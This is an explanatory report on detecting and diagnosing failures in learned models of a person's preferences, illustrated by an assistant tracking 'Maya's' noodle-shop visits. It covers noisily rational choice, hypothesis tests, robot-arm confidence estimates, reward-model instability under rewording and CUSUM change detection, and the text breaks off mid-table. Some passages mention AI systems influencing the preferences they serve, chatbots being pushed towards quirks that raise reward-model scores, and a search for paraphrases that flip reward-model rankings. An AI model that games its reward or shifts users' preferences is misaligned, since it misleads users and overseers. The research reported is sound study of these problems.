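# Tracking a Learned Model of Preferences over Time: Verification, Diagnosis and Credit Assignment

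## What a model of someone's preferences contains

A preference model is an agent's estimate of what a person or another agent wants, with a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Recommender systems and software assistants build such models from clicks, purchases, answers and corrections, and economists build them from market choices. A model that fitted last year's behaviour may fail this year because the person has changed, circumstances have changed, or the model always contained an error that earlier behaviour hadn't revealed. Tracking preferences means noticing when the predictions begin to fail, working out why, and repairing the faulty part of the model.

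*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing techniques for aligning AI systems with people's preferences represent those preferences with a single function that never changes.

Suppose Maya stops at a noodle shop on 90% of her walks home from work. A software assistant on her phone has learned this pattern and plans her evenings around it. On Tuesday, the assistant predicts that she will stop, but she walks past.

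### The parts of the model

A model that can handle new situations has to separate the things that jointly produce the behaviour. If the assistant stored only the number 90%, that would work well while everything stayed the same, but it would not help if the shop doubled its prices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) make this separation for simulated walkers choosing where to eat, and infer all the parts together from a few observed routes.

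The utility function, which machine-learning researchers often call a reward function, gives each outcome a number for how much Maya wants it. Her beliefs are what she thinks is true of the world, rightly or wrongly, for example that the shop is open tonight. The planner is the procedure that turns her utilities and beliefs into actions. Any variation in her actions that these three don't explain is chance.

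The planner is easy to overlook because a perfect one would add no information of its own, but real planners do. Evans and colleagues give some of their agents hyperbolic discounting, a habit well known in psychology, which values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but reverses that choice when the thirtieth day arrives. One simulated agent doesn't foresee such reversals, so it takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Another agent with similar preferences foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. If Maya sets out each evening meaning to cook but gives in when she smells broth, then 90% overstates how much she values noodles.

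### Noisily rational choice

Maya does not stop every evening, so the planner needs a rule for imperfect choice. The usual one is noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann rationality, after a formula from statistical mechanics:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Each option has a weight of exp(β × expected value), and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight. Suppose β is 1, going straight home has value 0, and stopping for noodles has value 2.2. The weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2.2) ≈ 9, so Maya stops with a probability of about 90%. If the value of stopping halves to 1.1, its weight drops to about 3 and the probability to about 75%.

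The parameter β measures how consistently choices follow differences in value. At β = 0 Maya picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the best option approaches 1. Doubling β to 2 while the gap stays at 2.2 raises the chance of a stop to almost 99%. But β = 2 with a gap of 1.1 gives 90%, the same as β = 1 with a gap of 2.2. Her choices depend only on the product of β and the gap, so, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a calibration task in which the values are already known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ask people to pursue a goal whose reward function the researchers have set, then choose the β that makes the people's answers most probable.

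A bad guess at β distorts the learner's conclusions. Suppose the assistant keeps the gap at 2.2 but sets β at 3. Tuesday's walk home then has a probability of about 1 in 730 instead of 1 in 10, and the assistant treats an ordinary lapse as near-proof that Maya never liked noodles. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chooses flawlessly, the true function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. They advise guessing too low rather than too high. But with a low β, a tracker takes longer to distinguish a real change of taste from noise.

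Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule from a chooser who settles for a satisfactory expected reward. Of all the ways of choosing that maintain that reward, the Boltzmann rule adds the fewest further assumptions, and β falls as the chooser tolerates a larger shortfall. Economists derive the same formula from a chooser who always takes the best option but whose utility has a random component that the observer cannot see. The noise is part of how Maya chooses in the first account, whereas in the second it comes from the assistant's ignorance of rain, headaches and phone calls, and better data would reduce it.

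The rule also has a well-known oddity in how it handles duplicate options. If an identical noodle shop opens next door, the weights become 9, 9 and 1, and the chance that Maya goes straight home falls from 10% to about 5%, although neither noodles nor home has become more or less attractive. This happens because the odds between two options do not depend on the other options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count that property among the rule's attractions. They object instead that people depart from their best choices systematically, while a noise term spreads errors evenly. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, respond by giving each judgement its own β, which is lower wherever a language model detects a probable bias. After training on data in which biased answers outnumbered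 sound ones three to one, their models chose the sound answer more often than models trained with a fixed β.

How much error the simplification causes depends on the bias. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to real behaviour improved the learned rewards even when people erred systematically. But a lower β only makes the learner less confident in what it infers from a choice, and cannot reverse the inference. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under the rule, at any positive β, smoking counts as evidence that the person wants to smoke. A model built on this rule can predict the person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

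### Tracking as a loop

Tracking is a loop in which the assistant predicts Maya's next choice, observes what she does, compares the two, assigns any error to some part of the model, and revises that part before predicting again. The assistant can conclude little from Tuesday's comparison alone, since an event with a 10% daily chance happens about three times a month. Assigning the error is harder because it has several possible causes. Maya may have tired of noodles, believed that the shop was closed, or planned badly and left work too late to stop, or it may be chance. The assistant may also have misread her all along, if she went there to see a friend behind the counter and never cared about the food. If the assistant lowers its estimate of how much Maya likes noodles when she only thought the shop was closed, it will stop suggesting them anywhere, even after she learns that the shop is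 open.

Builders of real systems face the same ambiguity at scale. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test for assistants that model their users, starts from more than a million anonymised social-media events, nearly 64% of which are skips. A skip may mean dislike, or it may mean that the user was busy, distracted or scrolling fast. The procedure infers a dislike only from many similar skips within a short time. This reduces errors from chance skips but protects less against lasting causes other than dislike, since a user who is busy all week also skips consistently.

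A model that tracks Maya's changing preferences represents them at time t with a variable, θ_t. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible θ_{t+1}, given θ_t and perhaps her circumstances. A choice rule, such as the Boltzmann formula, gives the probability of each action, given θ_t and her beliefs. Suppose Maya is either keen on noodles and stops for them on 90% of evenings, or tired of them and stops on 20%. If she is keen today, she has a 2% chance of being tired of them tomorrow, so the predicted probability that she stops tomorrow is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 88.6%.

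El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time*, fitted a model of this kind to commuters in Santiago, Chile. They used four one-week travel records, spread over 22 months, from before and after the city redesigned its whole public transport system. The hidden preferences were four travel styles (drivers, bus users, bus-and-metro users, car-and-metro users), which differed in the modes people considered and in how much they minded time and cost. The mix of styles shifted markedly with the redesign and stayed fairly stable afterwards. Individuals were more likely to keep their style from one period to the next than to switch. Four weeks of data from one city are not enough to establish a general rate of change, but the pattern suggests that the assistant can reasonably start by assuming that preferences persist and that large shifts cluster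 around large changes in surroundings.

Nobody observes θ_t directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how a learner can estimate its movement by searching for preferences that would make each observed choice likely under an assumed choice rule. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that rule. If the assistant wrongly treats Maya as a perfect planner, it will record her planning mistakes as changes of taste.

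Carroll and colleagues use θ more broadly, for a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. Their transition rule also depends on the AI system's actions, so the system can influence the preferences it serves. This report keeps beliefs outside θ_t so that a change of mind about the facts does not count as a change in what Maya wants.

### Tastes and beliefs

Maya wants to eat noodles because she enjoys them. She prefers to turn left at the corner only because she thinks it leads to an open noodle shop. Philosophers call a preference fundamental when someone wants an outcome for itself, and derived when someone wants an option because of what they believe it will bring. The everyday word for a fundamental preference is "taste".

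An observer can easily confuse a change in belief with a change in taste. Suppose a bowl of noodles is worth 5.2 to Maya and the detour to the shop lowers the value of stopping by 3, so that stopping is worth 2.2 when she is sure the shop is open. With β = 1, she then stops on 90% of evenings. If she becomes convinced that the shop has closed, she expects a detour and no noodles, so the value of stopping drops to −3 and the chance that she stops falls to about 5%. The same drop occurs if she knows the shop is open but no longer gets any pleasure from noodles. The two cases differ in what happens when someone tells her that the shop is open. In the first, she goes back to stopping on 90% of evenings, because her taste never changed. In the second, she still stops on only about 5%.

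New information can change tastes as well as beliefs. Suppose Maya falls ill after a meal and blames the shop. If she stays away because she thinks its kitchen is dirty, a clean inspection report should bring her back. But if the smell of broth now turns her stomach, the report will make no difference, even though her aversion began with a belief. The two cases differ in whether the change would disappear along with the belief.

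Standard models of rational choice often leave no room for genuine preference change. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that in these models, a rational agent's basic preferences stay fixed and only its information varies. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) relaxes this assumption in steps. Its first model allows only new information, its second also allows changes in a person's prior beliefs, and its third also allows changes in fundamental desires.

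### Explaining change without changing tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as fixed over time and the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or information.

They suppose that people want market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce the more basic things they want. A music lover, for example, produces musical appreciation by listening, and past listening builds skill. As skill grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time, so the person consumes more of it even though their tastes haven't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect. Past use reduces the capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, heroin use rises while euphoria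 falls. Habit saves people from having to search and decide afresh. Advertising changes what buyers believe they will get from a product, correctly or not.

If Maya went a month without noodles, an assistant that followed this advice would look for a price rise, a new route home, or a cookery course that had made a good dinner at home less work. A tracker that can explain every failed prediction by a new taste can fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. Stigler and Becker object to the "endless degrees of freedom" that changing tastes provide. The assistant can check whether the price rose, and if it did, predict that Maya will return if the price comes down.

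This approach also has less obvious drawbacks. Some of the circumstances in these explanations, such as a stock of musical skill, are no easier to observe than tastes, and a tracker that can freely add hidden stocks regains the degrees of freedom that fixing tastes removed. A stock of skill that depends on past listening and shapes future choices also needs its own transition rule and choice rule, so the assistant would still be estimating a hidden quantity that changes over time. And some changes very probably do affect tastes themselves, since growing up, illness and heroin all alter the brain. An assistant that has ruled out such changes will keep searching for a price change that never happened.

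Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how well it explains widespread or persistent behaviour. The assistant has a different problem, which is to explain one woman's dinners. Like them, it can check circumstances and beliefs first, while keeping a change of taste in its hypothesis space, the set of explanations it can consider.

After Tuesday's walk home, the assistant has three questions to answer. The first is whether its model of Maya is still right, in which case the miss was just the one evening in ten it should expect. The second is which part of the model is at fault if the model is wrong. The third is whether checking changes the answer, since asking Maya if she has stopped liking noodles may lead her to form an opinion she did not have before.

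## Testing whether the model still predicts behaviour

Suppose the assistant keeps counting, and over the next 20 evenings Maya stops at the noodle shop 10 times, when a 90% rate would give about 18. The assistant's second hypothesis is that she has tired of noodles and now stops on 20% of evenings. The assistant can use Bayes' rule to tell decisively which of the two rates the evidence favours, but not whether either is right.

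### A posterior only compares explanations

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the stopping rate is 0.9, a particular sequence of 10 stops and 10 misses has a probability of 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the rate is 0.2, the probability is 0.2¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 315 times as large. With equal priors, the rate of 0.2 gets a posterior probability of 315/316, or about 0.997.

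Yet someone who really stops on 20% of evenings would stop about 4 times in 20, and would stop 10 or more times only about 0.3% of the time. The posterior favours the rate of 0.2 because 0.9 fits even worse, since it would produce 10 or fewer stops about 7 times in a million. Rescaling hides how badly both hypotheses fit. If the assistant adds a third hypothesis, a rate of 0.5, the data are 87 times more likely under it than under 0.2, and it gets about 99% of the posterior.

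More data of the same kind makes the false certainty worse. If Maya stops on 20 of 40 evenings and the assistant considers only the original two rates, the posterior for 0.2 rises to 0.99999, while the chance that a rate of 0.2 would produce 20 or more stops falls to about 1 in 46,000. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, warn that a model with all the posterior probability can still be "almost arbitrarily incorrect", because it only has to give the observations a probability above zero.

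A Bayesian learner's predictions come arbitrarily close to the true course of play if its beliefs give some probability to every event that has a real chance of happening, according to a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer recounted in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015). The assistant's two hypotheses fail this condition if Maya's true rate is 0.5. Either rate could produce any finite run of evenings, but both give zero probability to her long-run average settling at 0.5, as it will. The assistant could add 0.5 to its list, but it can't list every habit a person might have, so it needs a way to test a hypothesis without having a better one to compare it with.

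### Testing a single hypothesis

The calculation for 20 evenings was easy because each hypothesis gave the same probability every evening. A realistic preference model gives different probabilities for a wet Monday and a Friday after payday. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of an agent with three possible actions. The hypothesis assigns the first of these actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0 and 0.4 over five rounds, so counting how often the agent took it is a poor test of the hypothesis. A tester who uses another score instead of a count still has to decide how low it must be to reject the hypothesis.

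Their solution is to let the hypothesis generate its own standard of comparison. Applied to Maya, the test works as follows:

1. Each evening, the assistant records what Maya did and the probabilities that the hypothesis gave for that evening.
2. It draws a simulated action from the same probabilities. Over time this builds up a second sequence, which certainly came from the hypothesis.
3. It scores both sequences for how well they match the hypothesis and subtracts the simulated score from the real one. The test statistic, T, is the average of these differences over all the evenings so far.
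4. It simulates N more sequences and calculates T for each of them in Maya's place. The results show how large T becomes by chance when the hypothesis is true.
5. It fits a curve to those N values, uses the curve to turn Maya's T into a p-value, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a chosen level.

In symbols, with a for the real actions, â for the simulated ones and z for the score,

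T = (1/t) × Σ [z(a₁ … a_τ) − z(â₁ … â_τ)], summed over τ from 1 to t.

One of their scores divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action, then averages the result over time. Under the hypothesis that Maya stops at the shop at a rate of 0.2, walking past scores 0.8/0.8 = 1 and stopping scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Over 20 evenings she stopped 10 times and walked past 10 times, which averages 0.625. If the hypothesis were true, the expected average would be 0.85, and one as low as 0.625 would be rare after 20 evenings. The score is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, despite its posterior of 0.997, and the assistant can calculate it without considering any other rate.

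No single score catches every error, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine several. A second score measures the average gap between the predicted probability of the action taken and that of an action drawn at random from the hypothesis. A third compares the overall frequency of each action with its average predicted probability. The three scores can still miss errors when combined. Suppose the hypothesis is that Maya decides whether to stop each evening as if by tossing a coin, but she actually stops every other evening. All three scores would be perfect or nearly perfect, because none of them depends on the order of her actions.

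Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that the fluctuations of T eventually follow a normal distribution. Their argument treats the successive differences as independent, which is doubtful, since the scores after 19 and 20 evenings have 19 evenings in common. This does not invalidate the test, because it estimates the distribution by simulation. Early on, the simulated values are often lopsided, so step 5 fits a skew-normal curve, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry.

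The p-value is also an approximation. A standard p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, whereas the test divides the height of the fitted curve at Maya's T by its height at the peak. On a symmetrical bell curve, this ratio drops below 0.01 only about three standard deviations from the centre, and chance produces a result that extreme about 0.24% of the time. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore stricter for this ratio than for a standard p-value.

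### How well the test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents whose action probabilities varied at random and did not depend on what other agents did. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, with 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. They rejected a hypothesis when its p-value fell below 0.01, and measured accuracy as the share of steps at which the test gave the right verdict.

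With 50 simulated sequences, accuracy was often close to 100%. Even with 10 sequences it averaged 90%, and increasing the number of sequences from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. The frequency score did very badly alone, because the average frequencies of any two random agents look the same, but adding either of the other scores mostly solved the problem. Each round of the test took less than 10 milliseconds, so a phone could run it every night.

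These figures somewhat overstate how well the test would work on someone's dinners. An average over ten thousand evenings, which is more than 27 years, is a poor guide to the first month, when the assistant most needs an answer. An assistant that runs the test every evening also risks another false alarm each time, and methods for detecting change in a sequence have to control that risk.

The results were more mixed for agents that adapted to the other player. These experiments used 78 simple two-player games and three kinds of agent. One kind followed leader, follower and trigger strategies, and the other two were decision trees and small neural networks that had evolved by playing each other. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses, but it often failed to reject wrong ones, whichever scores it used.

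This happens because the test is passive. A decision tree that responds to the other player's past moves has branches for moves that the other player may never make. If the hypothesis is wrong only about those branches, watching will never expose the error. The assistant has the same problem if it always recommends the same route home. Its model may be badly wrong about what Maya would do on another route, but the test will never detect this because she never takes one.

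When the testing agent chose its own moves at random, it visited more of the branches and accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. Accuracy remained relatively low for neural networks, partly because different networks can produce almost identical action probabilities. Random moves are a crude way to explore, and Albrecht and Stone point out that exploratory actions may change the behaviour of the agent under study.

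### What to do with a rejected model

If the test keeps rejecting a model, Albrecht and Stone suggest that the agent learn a new one by a different method, or fall back on a default policy such as minimax, which secures the best worst-case result. A cautious default for the assistant might be to stop rearranging Maya's evenings around noodles until it has a better model.

Rejection does not always call for such a response. With enough data, a test will reject almost any model, because almost every model is slightly wrong. If Maya's true rate is 88% and the model's is 90%, then after 10,000 evenings the gap is more than six standard deviations. Rejecting the model would be correct, but the assistant would plan her evenings much the same way with either figure. Albrecht and colleagues therefore treat usefulness as a separate question, and work out how closely a hypothesised behaviour must correspond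 to the real one for an agent to complete its task. A tracker should measure both how surprising its errors are and how much they worsen the assistant's decisions.

Rejecting a behavioural model also gives little guidance about which part to repair. The test treats the other agent as a black box that produces action probabilities, so it does not separate errors in the preference model's utility function, beliefs and planner. Robotics researchers have developed a test for one of these parts, the set of objectives that the learner can consider.

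### Low confidence in every objective

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup near a person. The person pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no concept of distance from people, but it tracks its height above the table, which the push happens to change, so it infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. It selects the objective that best explains the push without checking whether any of its objectives explains it well.

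Their remedy uses β, the consistency parameter in the Boltzmann rule. Most methods fix β in advance. In a fuller version of the work, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate β together with the objective, and call the result its situational confidence. The choice rule, written with costs instead of values, is

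P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β × C_θ(u)) / ∫ exp(−β × C_θ(ū)) dū

Here u is the person's input, θ lists the weight that the person gives to each feature of the task, and C_θ(u) is the cost of the resulting motion under those weights. The integral adds up the same expression over every input ū that the person could have given. After each input, the robot updates a joint belief about both unknowns:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

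Choices depend only on the product of β and the weights, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of every weight vector θ at 1, which makes β comparable across objectives. If the most probable β is below a set threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Low confidence also limits the damage from a misunderstood input. When β = 0, all inputs are equally likely under every objective, so the robot's beliefs about the objective don't change.

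To simplify Maya's case, suppose the assistant can represent only two objectives. Either Maya wants noodles, so that stopping at the shop is worth 1 more than going home, or she wants to get home early, so that stopping is worth 1 less. When she stopped on 90% of evenings, the noodle objective fitted best, at β = 2.2, and the best fit for the other was β = 0. Now that she stops on half of them, the best β is 0 for both, so neither objective explains her choices. Perhaps she goes to the shop to see her friend behind the counter, who works every other day, a motive the assistant cannot represent.

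### Tests with people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct objective. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model did not represent, confidence was appropriately low for every objective.

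The method failed when a known feature happened to vary with the missing one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. A single such path could produce high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered that confidence, because other participants had passed close to the laptop. The assistant could make the same mistake about Maya. If her friend worked every evening, Maya would make the same visits whether she wanted to see her friend or liked the noodles, and the noodle objective would get a high β.

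Updating a joint belief is too slow when a person is pushing a moving robot, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues derive a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalised. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, so the two pushes are similar and β̂ is high. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, a much gentler push would have produced the same drop, so the estimate is low. The person was then probably trying to change something else. The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that its known features explain the push, and the lower that probability, the less it changes its objective.

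Another 12 people then corrected the robot during four tasks. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in two of the tasks, but not in the other two. Each person used both the new method and a standard one with a fixed β. Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the features of the robot's motion and those of the ideal motion. When the model lacked the feature, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the model included it, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), although a study of this size could easily miss a small one.

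Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that detects its own confusion avoids learning the wrong lesson but still needs a new feature to learn the right one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes one way to teach a new feature. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to well away from it, and a neural network learns a quantity that falls along the path.

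### What a low β cannot reveal

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act. A low β means that the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every objective in the robot's set, given the Boltzmann rule. This may be because the set lacks the true objective, or because the set contains it but the person systematically departs from the rule. One of their tests shows the second problem. The robot's cost function for keeping a cup close to the table is minimised by lowering the cup at once and then sliding it along just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. Although the right objective was in the robot's set, a single demonstration was not enough to identify it clearly, and the robot needed all 12.

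A calibration task with a known goal, like the one Ghosal and colleagues used, would help distinguish the two cases. If Maya follows known goals closely but no objective in the model fits her evenings at a similar β, a missing objective becomes the more likely explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, because she may plan well in a calibration task but badly when she is tired and hungry.

Indifference causes a similar ambiguity. If Maya does not care whether she eats noodles or goes home, she will also stop about half the time, even though no objective is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β and looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. The paper notes that such variation can mean either that the person does not care about a feature or was not attending to it, and that demonstrations alone cannot show which.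 The robot therefore tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues point out that failures become harder to detect as the set of objectives grows. When the set is small, behaviour that none of its objectives explains looks random, so the failure is easy to see. A very flexible set will usually contain some objective that fits any single input, so β stays high and the robot detects no problem. Adding hypotheses helped the assistant when it had only the rates 0.9 and 0.2, but each addition also makes it easier for a wrong explanation to fit. Only more data, from more varied situations, reduces the chance that one wrong objective can explain everything.

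### Rankings that change with the wording

So far, the learned model has given the same output for the same question. Reward models, which developers use to train and evaluate chatbots, don't always do this. A reward model is a neural network that scores answers to a prompt, usually after training on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. The training typically assumes that people choose between the two answers according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so the probability of preferring one depends only on the difference between their scores.

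*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a case unstable when a reward model ranks two answers correctly but reverses the ranking after a rewording that preserves the substance of both and would not change people's own preference. If the assistant relied on such a model, it might rank "noodles at the corner shop" above "dinner at home" on Monday, but below it on Tuesday, when a calendar entry called the place "the ramen bar on the corner". Its prediction would then fail even though Maya's preferences had not changed.

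To find such cases, that paper's method identifies the words that most affect a score and has GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating this until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. Across four reward models, it reversed between 30.7% and 53.2% of the rankings each model had initially got right on answer pairs from a harmlessness test. For one leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 41.0%.

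Those rates come from a deliberate search for wording that flips the ranking, so they overstate how often an ordinary paraphrase would do it. Some of the rewordings are also debatable. In one published example, the reworded version of a measured reply to someone who drinks to relax begins with "Wow", and a reader might reasonably like it less. For comparison, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used paraphrases that did not target any particular model, and they lowered the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model by about 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question.

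Other superficial changes reduced accuracy more. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%, which suggests that the models had partly learned to reward the box. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed this, because all of its questions followed the same pattern. Failures found by deliberate search also matter, because training pushes a chatbot towards whatever raises its score, including quirks of wording.

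Repairs have had partial success. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This cut the average loss of accuracy across all their changes to ordinary chat questions from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 93.6% to 90.5%. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead examines the reward model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into many features, few of which are active at once. On the harmlessness test, a classifier that used these features distinguished the ranking-flipping paraphrases from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for one that used the raw activity. Correcting the rankings was harder, and the stronger of the paper's two methods overall restored between 21% and 65% of the paraphrased pairs.

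The assistant can run a rewording test without waiting for Maya to do anything. It describes the same two evenings in several ways and checks whether the model ranks them the same way each time. This takes seconds, while observing another 20 evenings takes weeks, so the assistant should run the test before concluding that her tastes have changed. People's choices can also depend on wording, so a reversal counts against the model only if Maya would have chosen the same evening under either description.

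## Telling a change of preferences from noise

Suppose the assistant's model of Maya has passed the rewording test, and she then misses the noodle shop three evenings in a row. If she still stops there on 90% of evenings, the chance of missing any three given evenings is 1 in 1,000. But the assistant checks every evening, so a run of three misses will occur about once in three years even if her preferences haven't changed. The assistant needs a method that combines the evidence from recent evenings and lets it set the rate of false alarms.

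### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It tests the old rate of behaviour against a specific new one. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether Maya's stopping rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. Each evening it takes the probability of what she did at the new rate, divides it by the probability at the old rate, and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. A miss adds ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95, and a stop adds ln(0.3/0.9) = −1.10. The total never falls below zero:

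W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n)

Here W_n is the total after n evenings and ℓ_n is the amount that evening n adds. The assistant raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, such as 4. Three misses in a row take the total from zero to 1.95, 3.89 and 5.84, so the third miss sets off the alarm. One stop among the three misses does not prevent the alarm, since miss, miss, stop, miss gives totals of 1.95, 3.89, 2.79 and 4.74. With two stops among the misses, the total after the third miss would be 3.64, which is too low to set off the alarm.

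The floor at zero stops old evidence from hiding a new change. While Maya keeps to her 90% rate, the sum of the ℓ values falls by an average of 0.79 an evening. Without the floor, a year of ordinary behaviour would take the total to about −290, and she would then have to miss about 150 evenings in a row to set off the alarm. The floor also helps date the change, because the most likely starting point is just after the total was last at zero.

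Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. For Maya, the averages work out as follows:

| Alarm level | Evenings until a false alarm, if her rate is still 0.9 | Evenings to detect a fall to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 378 | 4.7 |
| 6 | about 2,350 | 6.4 |

Each step of 2 makes false alarms about six times rarer and adds less than two evenings of delay. This trade-off is favourable in general. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), when false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, divided by the average amount each observation adds after the change. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as the permitted rate of false alarms approaches zero, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay to first order. *Beyond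 boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind.

A small change takes much longer to detect. Xie and colleagues simulate a measurement whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, which is too little to see on a graph. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A level of 1 would have detected it sooner but raised a false alarm at observation 112.

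These guarantees assume that the assistant knows both rates and that the evenings are independent. If Maya's rate falls to 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total still falls on an average evening, so the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run of misses. That takes about 22 evenings on average. If she has flu for a week, her misses are not independent, and the alarm goes off even though her taste for noodles has not changed, because CUSUM detects changes in behaviour whatever their cause.

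An alarm also doesn't show whether the change will last. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,554 sustained histories of a user's interest in one category of social-media content. The interest kept renewing itself in 77% of them and faded in 13%. They found sudden bursts of interest more ambiguous, because a burst may reflect a passing need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest.

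The best alarm level also depends on how often real changes happen. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated these on a seven-point scale before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of those moves are probably noise, since people do not rate the same thing identically every time. Still, an assistant told that Maya has a new job could reasonably lower its alarm level for a few weeks.

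A model that notices a life event must still infer which preferences it changed. Li and colleagues also gave 25 AI models six months of simulated conversation, in which a user mentioned a life event without saying which preferences it had changed. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated one more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly, against 20% for guessing. Two of the newest models were 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate when an added sentence stated the change, so a large part of the difficulty was inferring it.

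### A test with no formula for utility

CUSUM needs a probability for each action before and after the change. Economists have a test that needs neither these probabilities nor a formula for the utility function. It uses purchases made at different prices and assumes only that people prefer more to less and choose the best option they can afford.

Suppose Maya spends $50 a week on two foods. In the first week, a bowl of noodles costs $10 and a plate of dumplings costs $5, and she buys 4 bowls and 2 plates. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 bowls and 4 plates.

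| | Price of noodles | Price of dumplings | Maya buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $10 | $5 | 4 noodles, 2 dumplings | $50 | $40 |
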